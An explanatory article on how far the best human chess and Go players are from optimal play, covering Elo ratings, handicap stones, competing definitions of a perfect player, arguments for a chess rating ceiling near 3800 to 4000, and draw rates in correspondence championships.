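# How far the best human players of chess and Go are from optimal play

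## What is being measured, and in which units

The strongest chess and Go players are now computer programs, called engines. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the leading Go professionals, in 2016. Engines are not perfect either, since newer versions beat older ones, which would be impossible if the older ones made no mistakes. The distance from a champion to an engine is therefore only part of the distance from a champion to optimal play. That full distance is the headroom, and nobody can measure it by playing a match because no optimal player exists.

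Estimates of how far the best players are from optimal play vary widely. Chess players measure skill with a rating, and some arguments put a perfect player's rating between 3500 and 4000, while others put it above 5000. Go players measure differences in skill in handicap stones, which are extra stones the weaker player has on the board before the game starts. Guesses at how many a champion would need against a perfect opponent start at two.

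The best human's chess rating is easier to determine than the ceiling, though it changes. For years, 2850 was a good round figure for Magnus Carlsen of Norway, but it is now on the high side. RIA Novosti's *Непомнящий поднялся с 22-го на 16-е место в рейтинге FIDE* (2026) gives the December 2026 list of FIDE, the international chess federation, with Carlsen at 2804 and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura at 2792 each. Carlsen lost 19 points in the preceding month and is the only player still above 2800, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). He was rated 2840 in March, as *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026) shows, and 2872 in FIDE's *December rating list* (2019). These swings of up to 70 points are small beside the 1500-point gap between a ceiling of 3500 and one of 5000.

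### Why a perfect strategy exists

Neither game involves chance or hidden information, and the rules bring every game to an end. Chess has draw rules for repeated positions and for long stretches without a capture or a pawn move. Most Go rule sets forbid a player to recreate an earlier position, and the Japanese rules can void a game that keeps repeating the same positions.

Perfect play exists in both chess and Go. *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), a master's thesis on a chess engine that learned by playing itself, gives the procedure for finding it in a dozen lines of code. A finished position scores 1 if the side to move has won, −1 if it has lost and 0 for a draw. For any other position, the procedure scores the position after each legal move from the opponent's point of view, reverses the sign, and keeps the highest result. Working back from finished games gives every position, including the first,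 a game-theoretic value, which is the result when both sides play without error. In chess this value is a win, a draw or a loss. In Go it can be a margin in points.

A player who knew all these values and never made a move that worsened the position's value would be minimax-optimal. This is the most basic meaning of "perfect", but not the only one, because such a player need not try to make a fallible opponent make mistakes.

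The procedure is practical for noughts and crosses, where the nine squares allow at most 9! = 362,880 orders of play. Chess offers about 35 legal moves in a typical position and lasts about 80 plies (a ply is one move by one side), so the tree of possible games has roughly 35^80, or 10^123, branches. Storing each position once instead of following every route to it leaves about 10^46 positions, a figure Lai also cites, which is still far too many to search. Tablebases, which are databases of exact values, cover only positions with a few pieces, and a game of chess starts with 32.

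Go has even more positions than chess. Each of the 361 points on the board is empty, black or white, which allows up to 3^361 arrangements, about 10^172, though not all of them are legal. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) cites a proof that Go on ever larger boards is EXPTIME-complete, which means that the worst-case time for any exact method must grow exponentially as the board grows. According to the paper, results of this kind cannot compare particular board sizes, so the proof does not explain why the ordinary board is hard. It is hard because it has so many positions. Nobody has solved either game from its starting position.

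### Rating points

The Elo rating, which FIDE uses, is a number fitted to results so that the difference between two players predicts their average score against each other. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If the opponent's rating is D points above a player's own, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

For D = 200, 10^(200/400) is about 3.16, so the weaker player's expected score is E = 1/4.16, or about 0.24, and the stronger player's is about 0.76. For D = 400, E is 1/11, about 0.09, and for D = 800 it is 1/101, just under 0.01. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. A much weaker chess player is more likely to draw than to win, so the last column of the table shows how often they would have to draw to reach their expected score if they never won.

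| Rating difference | Weaker player's expected score | Draws needed if he never wins |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24% | about one game in 2 |
| 400 | 9.1% | one in 5 or 6 |
| 800 | 0.99% | one in 50 |
| 1200 | 0.1% | one in 500 |
| 2200 | 0.0003% | one in 158,000 |

The last two rows roughly correspond to Carlsen playing a perfect player rated 4000 or 5000. The best human would draw once in several hundred games under the lower estimate of the ceiling, and practically never under the higher one.

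The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 500 points to every rating in a group of players changes no prediction. A rating therefore means something only within a pool of players who meet each other, directly or through common opponents. This complicates estimates of headroom, because humans and engines mostly play in separate pools. Lai put the best engines of 2015 above 3200, against Carlsen's 2853 at the time, but added that computers and FIDE-rated players had played too few games against each other to establish how the two pools' ratings relate. If an engine list's ratings are 200 points too high relative to FIDE's, a ceiling of 4000 on that list is 3800 on the FIDE scale.

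A rating ceiling makes sense only if the Elo formula is applied without a cap on rating differences. A contributor to the Lichess forum thread *is there a maximum theoretical elo* says that FIDE counts any difference above 400 points as exactly 400. An anonymous post is weak evidence for a regulation, and FIDE may have changed the rule or limited it to some players. Under such a cap, a favourite 800 points ahead needs only 91 points from 100 games to keep his rating, while the uncapped formula predicts a score of 99, so he would keep gaining rating. The contributor concludes that FIDE ratings have no upper bound, which is right if the cap applies to everyone, because a perfect player with a supply of weak opponents would climb forever.

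The uncapped formula, however, fits large rating gaps badly. Cauwet and her co-authors calculated the gap between the weakest and strongest of a set of programs in two ways: by adding up the gaps between neighbours on the ladder, and from the strongest program's results against the weakest. The two figures would agree if the Elo model held, but they did not in these experiments, which were mostly on small board games such as NoGo and Y.

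Suppose five steps of 200 points separate two players. By the formula, the weaker one should score 0.3%. If the stronger one blunders or crashes often enough to let him score 2%, a direct match shows a gap of 676 points instead of 1000. Cauwet and colleagues suggest models in which the chance of winning never falls to 0 or rises to 1, whatever the ratings. This matters a good deal for headroom, because a gap of 1000 points or more is in practice always a sum of shorter gaps, and one side wins almost every game in a direct match over that distance.

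### Stones and points

Go has a second unit. The players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and at the end they count the territory each controls. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points called komi. Komi is 6.5 points under Japanese rules, and the half point prevents ties. When the players differ in strength, the weaker takes Black and starts with two or more handicap stones on the board, and White moves first. Komi is then usually cut to half a point.

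KataGo, an open-source Go engine, can estimate how many points a handicap stone is worth, because it predicts the final margin as well as the chance of winning. *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations*, an undated page by a Go enthusiast who ran the engine on a home computer, lists KataGo's estimates of Black's lead for each handicap.

| Black's stones | Lead with 0.5 komi | Lead with 6.5 komi | Black's winning chance with 6.5 komi |
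|---|---|---|---|
| Even game | 4.8 | −0.2 | 48.6% |
| 2 | 18.4 | 12.4 | 95.3% |
| 3 | 32.1 | 24.9 | 99.3% |
| 4 | 47.3 | 40.3 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 59.9 | 53.8 | 99.9% |
| 6 | 72.8 | 67.7 | 100% |
| 9 | 107.3 | 105.3 | 100% |

A two-stone handicap in Go is worth about 18 points, and each further stone adds about 12 to 15, a little less near the top of the handicap range. Black already moves first in an even game, so the two-stone figure is not twice the value of one stone.

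Without komi, moving first gives Black an advantage of c points. If Black passes his first turn, White gets that advantage instead, so the pass loses 2c points, which is the value of one extra move. In the KataGo runs, an opening pass loses 11 to 12 points, so c is about 6, which explains why komi is close to that. Two handicap stones give Black the first-move advantage plus one extra move, or 3c, which is about 18 points. Each further stone should add another 2c, about 12 points, though the estimates are mostly a little higher.

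One person produced these numbers with one engine and expects them to change. The table allows a rough check on their precision, because cutting komi from 6.5 to 0.5 should raise Black's lead by six points. The lead rises by 5.0 points in the even game, 6.0 at two stones and 7.2 at three, but by only 2.0 at nine. At twelve stones it is larger with komi at 6.5, 147.7 points to 147.0, which cannot be true of the real values. According to the page, an engine that is far ahead plays safe moves and gives up points, since a win by 50 counts no more than a win by 100. The figures for small handicaps, which are the relevant ones for a champion, are therefore probably accurate to a point or so, and those for large handicaps are less accurate.

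In Go, the score is a natural measure of distance from optimal play. By five or six handicap stones, the winning chance is practically 100% and can no longer distinguish a large advantage from a huge one, but the lead in points keeps growing by a dozen or so per stone. If two players split their games evenly at a two-stone handicap, the weaker one gives away about 18 points more per game than the stronger. The handicap at which a champion broke even against an opponent who gave away nothing would therefore measure the champion's own point loss, the total the champion's moves give up compared with the best ones.

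The rules of chess provide no comparable unit. Checkmate with a queen to spare counts the same as checkmate with a single pawn left, and the game-theoretic value of any position is a win, a draw or a loss. Engines print scores, often in units of a pawn, and the simplest scoring function adds up the pieces at 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. But programmers choose that scale, and as Lai explains, a higher score only has to mean a better chance of winning. The exact relation is usually unknown. A chess player's distance from perfect play therefore has to be estimated from results against other players, which is why the chess estimates are in rating points and rely heavily on the Elo formula.

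Stones do not convert to rating points at a fixed rate. Amateur Go ranks run from about 20 kyu for a near-beginner down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan, and by custom one rank corresponds to one handicap stone. Cauwet and colleagues report figures that S. Ravera compiled from the European Go Federation's ratings. Between 20 kyu and 6 kyu, the stronger player needs a lead of 400 points on that scale, about four ranks, to win 75% of even games. Between 4 dan and 6 dan, a lead of 100 points, or one rank, is enough. A one-stone difference in skill therefore raises the stronger player's win rate far more among strong players than among weak ones, so a gap of two stones between the best humans and optimal play could correspond to a very large gap in rating.

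### The ladder below the champion

Cauwet and her colleagues wanted to measure a related quantity, how deep a game is in human terms. One existing measure, depth, is the length of the longest chain of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time. A 60% score corresponds to a gap of about 70 Elo points. They refined this measure into playing-level complexity, which is the rating of the best available player minus the rating of the worst.

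Estimates of this sort put the depth of Go at about 40 levels, chess at 16, checkers at 8 and poker at 1 or 2. The order is plausible, but the numbers are rough because they mix sources that seem to use different thresholds. The estimate for 9×9 Go is a depth of 14 over a range of about 2200 rating points, from a random player to the best program on a public server, but 2200 points make about 31 steps by the estimate's own conversion.

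Both measures depend entirely on which players are included, and depth has no meaning unless the set is restricted to sensible players. In the paper's example, each player has a number and encodes it in their first few stones, and the player with the higher number resigns. Player 1 then beats player 2, who beats player 3, and so on. The length of this chain doubles with every extra bit the stones can encode, even though none of the players can play Go.

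Playing-level complexity doesn't measure headroom, because it counts down from the best available player, who is a champion or an engine and not a perfect player. Cauwet and colleagues therefore label their figures for the well-known games as lower bounds. On Lai's figures for 2015, a beginner who knows the rules of chess has a rating of about 1000 and Carlsen had 2853, a range of some 1850 points. That range would be the same whether perfect play began 50 points above Carlsen or 3000. Noughts and crosses also has a range of skill, from a small child to any attentive adult, but it has no headroom because the adult already plays perfectly. Adding an optimal player to the set would raise the human figure by exactly the headroom, but that player's rating is unknown.

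## Which optimal player is meant

A perfect player's rating is hard to determine partly because perfect players can differ in the moves they choose. Several moves often keep the game-theoretic value of a position, and a minimax-optimal player may choose any of them. The choice does not affect the result against another perfect player, but it can decide whether a fallible opponent holds a drawn position.

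If chess is a draw, a minimax-optimal player averages at least half a point a game against any opponent, and can score more only if the opponent makes mistakes. Once an opponent blunders into a lost position, the optimal player keeps the win, but it has no reason to make such a blunder more likely. Games with hidden information have the same limitation. An optimal strategy there cannot lose on average but may fail to exploit any of a very weak opponent's mistakes, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021).

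*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measured the gap in two small games of this kind. Against a badly flawed program, an almost perfect strategy took 30% of the possible winnings in Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, and 87% in Liar's Dice. The percentages do not carry over to chess, which has no hidden information, but they show how much safe play can fail to win from a weak opponent.

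### Four candidates

Four players could reasonably be called "optimal". The first three in the table are all minimax-optimal and differ only in how they break ties.

| Player | How it chooses | In a drawn chess position | Can it lose from a drawn start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent player | At random among the moves that keep the game-theoretic value | Any drawing move, all equally likely | No |
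| Quick finisher | The same, but wins as fast and loses as slowly as possible | Any drawing move, all equally likely | No |
| Engine-guided player | A strong engine picks among the moves that keep the value | The engine's favourite drawing move | No |
| Best response | Scores the most against one particular opponent | Whatever that opponent handles worst, even a losing move | Yes, against other opponents |

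Nobody has proved that chess is a draw, but strong engines almost always draw with each other from the normal starting position, and most people who work on them consider the question settled. Cosmo, the author of the chess engine Viridithas, wrote in a discussion of perfect chess on the forum LessWrong that all of White's 20 legal first moves draw except moving the f-pawn one square and moving the g-pawn two. The indifferent player would choose each of the other 18 equally often, including the rook's-pawn moves, so it would play one of the two most popular moves, a two-square advance of the king's or queen's pawn, in one game out of nine.

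The same thing happens on every later move. In a comfortable position many bad moves still draw, so the player often picks one and the position gets worse. As it gets worse, fewer moves hold the draw. When only one is left, the player always plays it, so the position can come close to being lost but never becomes lost. The opponent, meanwhile, still has the whole draw margin, which is how far a position can worsen before it is lost against perfect play. A strong engine will hardly ever give up that much, so the two would draw almost every game.

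A complete tablebase would play like the quick finisher. It could list the number of moves to checkmate in every won or lost position, but a drawn position has no such number, so moves that keep the draw would still be tied, including at the start of the game. An ordinary engine with unlimited computing power would have the same problem. Searching every line to the end would replace its graded scores with win, draw and loss, so it would no longer prefer the drawn positions that look better.

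The indifferent player's rating would depend mostly on its opponents' ratings. Suppose it drew 98 games in 100 with grandmasters and won the other two. The Elo formula would put that 51% score 7 points above the grandmasters' average. The same results against engines rated 3600 would give it a rating of 3607. An engine that beat the grandmasters in 99 games out of 100 would be rated about 800 points above them, far ahead of the indifferent player, even though the indifferent player never makes a mistake. Other minimax-optimal players could do worse. One could offer a draw in every drawn position and, if the opponent refused, play whichever drawing move an engine rates lowest. If every opponent accepted, it would score 50% against beginners and champions alike.

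The indifferent player would look much stronger in engine competitions than in games from the usual starting position. Cosmo explains that these competitions start from positions that favour one side, because games from the normal start would show almost no difference between programs. The organisers pick openings where the better side is about as likely to win as to be held to a draw, and each pair of programs plays both sides. A minimax-optimal player could never lose such a pair of games. If the opening is a true win, it wins with the better side, and if the opening is a true draw, it at least draws both games. It would gain a point or half a point whenever the other program slipped, and in positions this close to the border between a win and a draw, even a small slip can change the result.

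The engine-guided player keeps up the pressure in drawn positions and is closer to what people imagine when they ask about perfect chess. Its advantage over the engine that guides it may still be tiny. Cosmo estimates that Stockfish 17, one of the strongest engines, has a less than 1% chance of beating itself from the normal starting position. If it won one game in 100 against itself, lost one and drew 98, a guided copy that avoided the one losing mistake would win one and draw 99, a gain of three or four rating points. The definition also leaves open which engine to use and how long it may run, so the "perfect" player's rating depends partly on those choices.

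### Breaking ties with small accidents

One way to break ties without relying on an engine is to assume that each intended move has a tiny chance, perhaps one in 100,000, of being replaced by a random legal move. A player who allows for this will prefer drawn positions in which such an accident hurts the opponent more.

Capitelli and Privitelli (2020), in *Playing through a noisy channel (and knowing it)*, worked out the mathematics of such games. Let N(v) be the chance that the player to move wins from position v, and let ψ(w, u) be the chance that the intended move w comes out as u. Then

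N(v) = max (over w) Σ (over u) ψ(w, u) × (1 − N(u)).

Their smallest example is Nim with three counters, in which players take turns removing counters and whoever takes the last one wins. Without accidents, the first player wins by taking all three and loses by leaving two or one. Capitelli and Privitelli have the players send each move as two binary digits that may flip on the way. If each digit flips with probability 0.1, taking all three wins 83% of the time, leaving two wins 19% and leaving one wins 10%. Leaving two is therefore better than leaving one, although ordinary theory treats them as equally bad.

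In chess, accidents would make some drawing moves better than others in the same way. If accidents are so rare that a whole game will probably pass without one, avoiding them is never worth giving up half a point, so the player remains minimax-optimal. Cosmo guesses that a player who assumes only the opponent has accidents would do even better against Stockfish, but a random legal move is a poor model of the mistakes strong engines make.

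### Playing the opponent

Cosmo describes the best response as a player who maximises the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw, given how the real opponent behaves. Such a player would make a theoretical blunder against Stockfish if Stockfish was going to miss the refutation.

Grandmasters already do a little of this. They may prepare an opening that an engine rates 0.3 of a pawn worse if they expect the opponent not to know it. Sometimes the tournament standings give them a reason. *Bluffing in Scrabble* (2025) points out that a player near the end of an event may need a win, which makes a safe draw worth nothing. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) gives an example from Fog of War chess, a variant with hidden information, in which a tactic wins at once at least half the time but leaves the player three points of material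 down if it fails. The tactic is probably the best move against a perfect opponent, but a slightly worse endgame is probably a safer way to beat a much weaker one.

Cosmo guesses that the minimax-optimal player and the best response are "likely thousands of Elo apart" when both play an engine like Stockfish. This is a strong claim, because if the minimax-optimal player draws every game, a player 2000 points better can draw only about one game in 50,000 and must win the rest. If the engine always plays the same move in the same position, the best response can repeat one winning game forever, if one exists, and the rating gap has no limit. If the engine's moves vary, the gap depends on how reliably the best response can steer it into losing positions.

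Timbers and colleagues noticed the same problem with exploitability, which is how far a player's score against its best response falls below the value of the game. By that measure, a strong chess program with one losing line is as bad as a program that always resigns. They proposed measuring how hard the best response is to learn, and trained programs to find it. In chess, their method beat an opponent taken from early in its training. It failed against versions trained for at least twice as long, because it never found a first win to learn from, even though the opponent could not get past the middling levels of Stockfish. If a strong engine can be beaten at all, a best response that beats it by a wide margin must exist, but nobody has shown Cosmo's gap in practice.

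### Why one rating cannot rank them

Suppose the best response to an engine relies on a losing move that the engine fails to punish. The best response beats the engine, and the engine draws with the indifferent player, but the indifferent player beats the best response because it never gives up a winning position. These results are non-transitive. Even if the best response needed no unsound moves, it could only draw with a minimax-optimal player.

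Elo ratings cannot represent this. Let the best response score 99% against the engine, the indifferent player 50% against the engine, and the best response 0% against the indifferent player. The first two results put the best response 800 points above both of the others, and the third result then looks like a miracle. What the ratings say depends on who plays whom:

| Games played | Top of the fitted ratings | Lead over the next player |
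|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers between all three | Indifferent player | About 130 points over the best response |
| 100 against the engine for each player, one between the two players | Best response | About 670 points over the indifferent player |

The three players have the same skills in both rows. Less obvious cycles can also cause problems. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024), which uses simulated games of rock-paper-scissors, warns that cycles can exist in the detailed winning chances of games that show no clear rock-paper-scissors pattern.

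Non-transitivity seems to be a modest problem among human chess players. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, counted cycles in over a billion online games. Cycles were most common in the middle of the rating scale, where most players are, and became rarer towards the top. This supports the ratings of grandmasters more than it supports estimates of a rating ceiling, because a best response is built to beat one opponent and is not a member of the pool.

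In a real example from Go, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the engine whose estimates of handicap stones appear above, and let it use KataGo's network to predict the replies. With less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, the attacker won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. It won by getting KataGo to lose a large group of stones that formed a ring. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions a move, the attacker won 72% of the time. The attacker loses to amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals. The attacker only approximates a best response, so KataGo's worst case could be even worse. A rating ceiling calculated from KataGo's results against ordinary opponents would not reflect this weakness.

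### Winning, and winning by more

The choice of perfect player matters even more in Go, because a half point in the komi rules out draws. In an even game, one colour is therefore lost from the first move against perfect play. A perfect player that cares only about winning, and is indifferent between moves that lead to the same result, plays at random with that colour because every move leaves the position lost. With the other colour it never loses, so it scores about 50% against any opponent good enough to beat random moves.

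The problem is worse in handicap games. With two stones on the board and komi at half a point, Black leads by about 18 points by KataGo's estimate, so every White move loses against a perfect opponent. The indifferent player would therefore choose among them at random. A wasted move early in the game loses 11 or 12 points, and this player could be a hundred points behind before Black made a serious mistake. So a player that is error-free by this definition could not give two stones to a decent amateur.

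A player who maximises the score avoids the absurdity. If White is 18 points behind, a move that leaves the deficit at 18 is better than one that makes it 30, so White keeps playing sensibly until Black's mistakes add up to more than 18 points. Exact score-maximising play is also minimax-optimal in the ordinary sense, because a player who keeps a positive margin wins. Chess has no margin of victory, so it has no equally natural choice of optimal player.

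Early Go engines of the AlphaGo type had a mild form of the indifferent player's problem. They maximised the chance of winning, and when that chance was close to 0 or 1 they could hardly tell good moves from bad. In 2019 Morandin, Amato and colleagues, in *SAI*, described a program for the small 9×9 board that dealt with this. Its network estimated two numbers for each position, the expected lead α and a steepness β that reflects how certain the lead is. The chance of winning with x bonus points is then

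σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x))).

If β = 0.5, a move that leaves the player 20 points behind gives about a 0.005% chance of winning, and one that leaves the player 25 points behind gives about 0.0004%. Noise in the search can easily hide that difference. If the program adds 20 imaginary bonus points to its score, the chances become 50% and 8%, and the better move is obvious. A setting controlled how far the program shifted in this way, from only trying to win to greedily seeking points as if every position were balanced. SAI beat a professional-level player while giving up 6 extra points, and recovered from severe disadvantages against weak opponents.

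Maximising the score is still not the best way to beat a human who has a large handicap. In *How much stronger can AI be?*, a Go server forum discussion, one contributor argues that a perfect player giving five stones would settle for modest territory from the start, since a perfect opponent would allow no more. A program that overplayed and set traps might lose by more to a perfect opponent but win more often against a professional. The contributor's example is a perfect player who wins 1% of games at five stones and a trickster who wins 50%. Those figures are invented, but the argument is sound, because a score-maximiser chooses its moves as if Black will always answer correctly, and a human with five stones will make mistakes.

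### Two distances

Headroom is the distance to error-free play, which in Go is measured against a score-maximising opponent. In chess it has to be a rating gap to some minimax-optimal player, and the gap depends on how that player chooses among equally good moves. The more useful optimal players to measure against are those that keep making the game difficult for their opponents, such as the engine-guided player. A rating estimate means little unless it implies a particular optimal player.

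The other distance is from a champion to the opponent who would score the most against that particular champion, so it is at least as large as the gap to any error-free player. Engines trained to beat humans while playing without a piece are crude steps toward such an opponent. A champion who lost two games in 100 to the indifferent player and drew the rest would be 7 rating points below that player, but an opponent who knew how to bring about those two losses on demand would win every game.

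## Arguments that put an upper limit on a chess rating

Setting an upper limit on chess ratings does not require a perfect player to measure against. If an engine is guaranteed to score at least a certain amount against any opponent, the Elo formula converts that score into a maximum for how far any opponent can be rated above the engine.

### Regan's top-class engine

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings and the quality of players' moves, gives an argument that chess ratings have an upper limit in his seminar notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (University at Buffalo, 2025).

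1. A strategy is a rule for choosing a move in every position, and it may choose at random with fixed probabilities. Regan calls a strategy "top-class" if it scores at least 25% on average against every opposing strategy.
2. The best engines may already be top-class. Regan thinks this is plausible for an engine that runs on ordinary hardware, has two hours a game plus 30 seconds a move, and varies its moves a little.
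3. A 25% score corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.75/0.25) = 191 rating points, which Regan rounds to 200.
4. Therefore no player can be rated more than 200 points above the engine Stockfish 17, which puts the limit in the 3800s.

Regan considers 3500 to 4000 the reasonable range for the rating of a perfect player. Carlsen is rated 2804, so he would be about 700 to 1200 points below perfect play, provided that engine and FIDE ratings are on the same scale.

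The definition covers every opponent, including minimax-optimal players and the best response to the engine. The engine therefore has to vary its moves, because a best response could beat a predictable engine the same way every time.

The 25% is a judgement, and the limit depends on it. The table uses a rating of 3650 for Stockfish 17, a round figure consistent with Regan's numbers.

| Score guaranteed against anyone | Draws needed if the engine never wins | Maximum gap | Rating limit |
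|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | one game in 2 | 191 | 3841 |
| 10% | one in 5 | 382 | 4032 |
| 5% | one in 10 | 512 | 4162 |
| 1% | one in 50 | 798 | 4448 |
| 0.04% | one in about 1,200 | 1350 | 5000 |

Even if the true guarantee were 1% rather than Regan's 25%, the limit would rise by only about 600 points. A limit above 5000 would mean that some opponent could beat Stockfish in all but one of every 1,200 games.

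The rating in the fourth step is uncertain. CCRL, a group that rates engines by playing them against each other, gives each program 15 minutes for every 40 moves. Stockfish is stronger with two hours, so if its rating comes from a list of this kind, the limit should be somewhat higher. The guarantee also applies only to games against Stockfish. A player who scored 75% against Stockfish, and beat weaker engines much more reliably than Stockfish does, could get a fitted rating more than 191 points above Stockfish's.

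### The evidence from draws

The main reason to think an engine could draw half its games against any opponent is that strong players draw more often as they improve. In the 1886 match that made Wilhelm Steinitz the first world champion, 75% of the games had a winner, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). In Carlsen's five title matches, less than 25% of the slow games had a winner.

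Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) lists the results of the first 32 world championship finals. The last row of the table adds the 33rd.

| Final | Years | Games | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 85 | 22 | 26% |
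| 10th | 1978–1984 | 120 | 52 | 43% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 105 | 71 | 68% |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 136 | 112 | 82% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 127 | 93% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 136 | 121 | 89% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 | 93% |

CCLA's totals agree with the ICCF's records where the two can be compared. CCLA counts 123 draws in 136 games in the 29th final, and ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final* also lists 136 finished games. For the 31st final, CCLA prints a drawing rate of 90.9%, but 121 draws in 136 games is 89%.

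The dip in the 32nd final has little to do with how the games were played. CCLA reports that the last-placed player lost 13 of his 16 games, and The Spectator reports that he seems to have forfeited nearly all of them. Another win came when an opponent entered a move incorrectly. Without the forfeits and that error, The Spectator counts 120 games with one ordinary win.

In the 33rd final, nobody won a game on the board. Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, died in December 2023 after drawing six of his 16 games, and he forfeited the other ten. Every other game was a draw, so the ten players who won by forfeit became joint champions (Chessgames.com biography, *Aleksandr Dronov*). The ICCF's record of Dronov's game with one of them, Olaf Hesse, shows a 1–0 result. According to a computer-chess forum thread started by Uski (2023), *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, the event had produced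 55 draws and no wins by late November 2023, and nine wins appeared in the weeks after Dronov's death.

The 34th final began on 20 December 2024, according to SchemingMind's *Chess News ICCF*. A contributor to the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* reported that its first 13 games were draws, and that the 2024 Candidates, the qualifying stage for the final, had 136 draws and one win. A single round robin of 17 players has only 136 games, so one of those figures is probably off by one.

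If these draws are a fair guide, the engines are much better than top-class. A common rule of thumb is that if an event has not happened in n trials, its true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 126 games without a loss on the board, that limit is 2.4%. A player who lost 2.4% of games to a perfect opponent and drew the rest would score 48.8%, which is only 8 rating points below that opponent.

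But the players in these events mostly consult the same engines. Uski joked that the 33rd final was 17 versions of Stockfish playing each other. If the engines all misjudge a position in the same way, neither side will notice, and the game may still end in a draw.

Engines have missed wins before. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship, describes one of his older wins. In a well-known line of the Sicilian Defence, the engines of the time recommended that White castle, which wins a pawn but leads to a drawn endgame. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a winning endgame, though the win was too far off for the engines to calculate. If two engines of that generation had played the line against each other, White would have castled, the game would have been drawn, and both sides would have appeared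 to play flawlessly.

Edwards thinks that newer engines based on neural networks have nearly eliminated such chances. His best hope in the 32nd final was slow manoeuvring behind a fixed pawn structure, where a plan may take dozens of moves to show results. Against Sergey Osipov, he spent 37 moves inducing one pawn advance. He believed he could force the next one too, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried something else and drew after 119 moves.

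In the Lichess thread, one contributor argued that a human still adds something to an engine, especially in the opening, and cited wins in the qualifying events as evidence that engines can improve. Another checked his example game and found that the loser had ignored the only good move, which even a weak engine finds at once. The winner of the only decisive game in the Candidates also profited from a move outside the engine's top five suggestions. These losses show that humans can spoil an engine's play, so they do not count against Regan's premise.

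### Where engines still go wrong

Competitions such as the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) reveal the engines' own mistakes by having them play pairs of games from lopsided openings, swapping sides between games. If one engine wins a pair by 1½ to ½, the other must have made a mistake. Either the opening was a draw and the other engine lost it, or the opening was a win and the other engine failed to win it.

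Mistakes by top engines appear only in a narrow band of positions. According to the Lichess thread, TCEC looks for openings that the engine evaluates at close to +1.00, because at +0.80 nearly every pair of games would end in two draws. From balanced openings, the order at the top of CCRL's rating list is "basically a coin toss". *2024 Evaluating Engines Endgame* (University of Alberta, 2024) notes that checks against tablebases also find errors in AlphaZero-style programs.

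Engines do make mistakes that lose half a point, but mostly in positions already close to the border between a draw and a loss. An opponent who starts from the usual position must first make the engine use up most of its draw margin. An ordinary strong player cannot do this, but a best response to the engine might, because it would steer toward positions that the engine wrongly evaluates as safe.

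To hold Stockfish below 25%, a best response would have to make it play losing moves about 70 times as often as it does against itself. This estimate assumes that Stockfish loses one game in 100 when it plays itself from the normal start, the upper end of the estimate by Cosmo, the engine author. Games between computers average about 64 moves by each side, so Stockfish would make a losing move about once in 6,400 moves. To score less than 25% without winning any games, it would have to lose more than half of them, which takes a losing move about once in 90.

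Nobody has shown an opponent exploiting a top chess engine at long time controls. The best reason to think it might be possible is that KataGo, which also looked very strong against ordinary opponents, lost badly to a program trained to beat it. But a chess player, unlike a Go player, can fall back on a draw, and Regan's engine would be harder to exploit because it varies its moves. His 25% figure therefore looks safe against error-free players who play normal chess, but much less certain against an opponent that plays the best response to the engine.

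### Friedel's 4000

Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, reaches a similar number with a shorter argument. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (August 2026), he argues that chess is a draw, so a sufficiently strong player can always get one. Once two players are both that strong, neither can beat the other and ratings stop rising, which he thinks happens at around 4000.

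The limit of 4000 is Friedel's own estimate. Much of the article is a conversation in which he asks ChatGPT to guess his reasoning and then to draw a curve of chess ratings that levels off at 4000. Because he specified where the curve should level off, it isn't independent evidence for the limit.

Chess ratings have an upper limit whether or not perfect play leads to a draw, because nobody can outscore a minimax-optimal player over a pair of games with the colours switched.

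Chess has a draw margin, so an engine can draw against perfect play without being perfect. The blog post *How strong are computer chess players* (2019) predicts that top ratings will bunch together for this reason. Its example is a match with 12 wins for one side, none for the other and 123,765 draws. Even if the winner were playing perfectly, the Elo formula would put the two players only about 0.03 points apart.

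This makes a low ceiling more plausible but does not place it at 4000. Friedel's test for the ceiling is that equal players can no longer beat each other, and by that test engines rated in the 3600s are nearly there already, at least from the normal starting position. One of his readers extrapolated from the rising share of draws in engine games and put the limit at 3700 to 3800, though extrapolations of that kind have problems of their own. Another reader pointed out that the premise concerns the traditional starting position. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, some starting positions might be so bad for Black that White can force a win.

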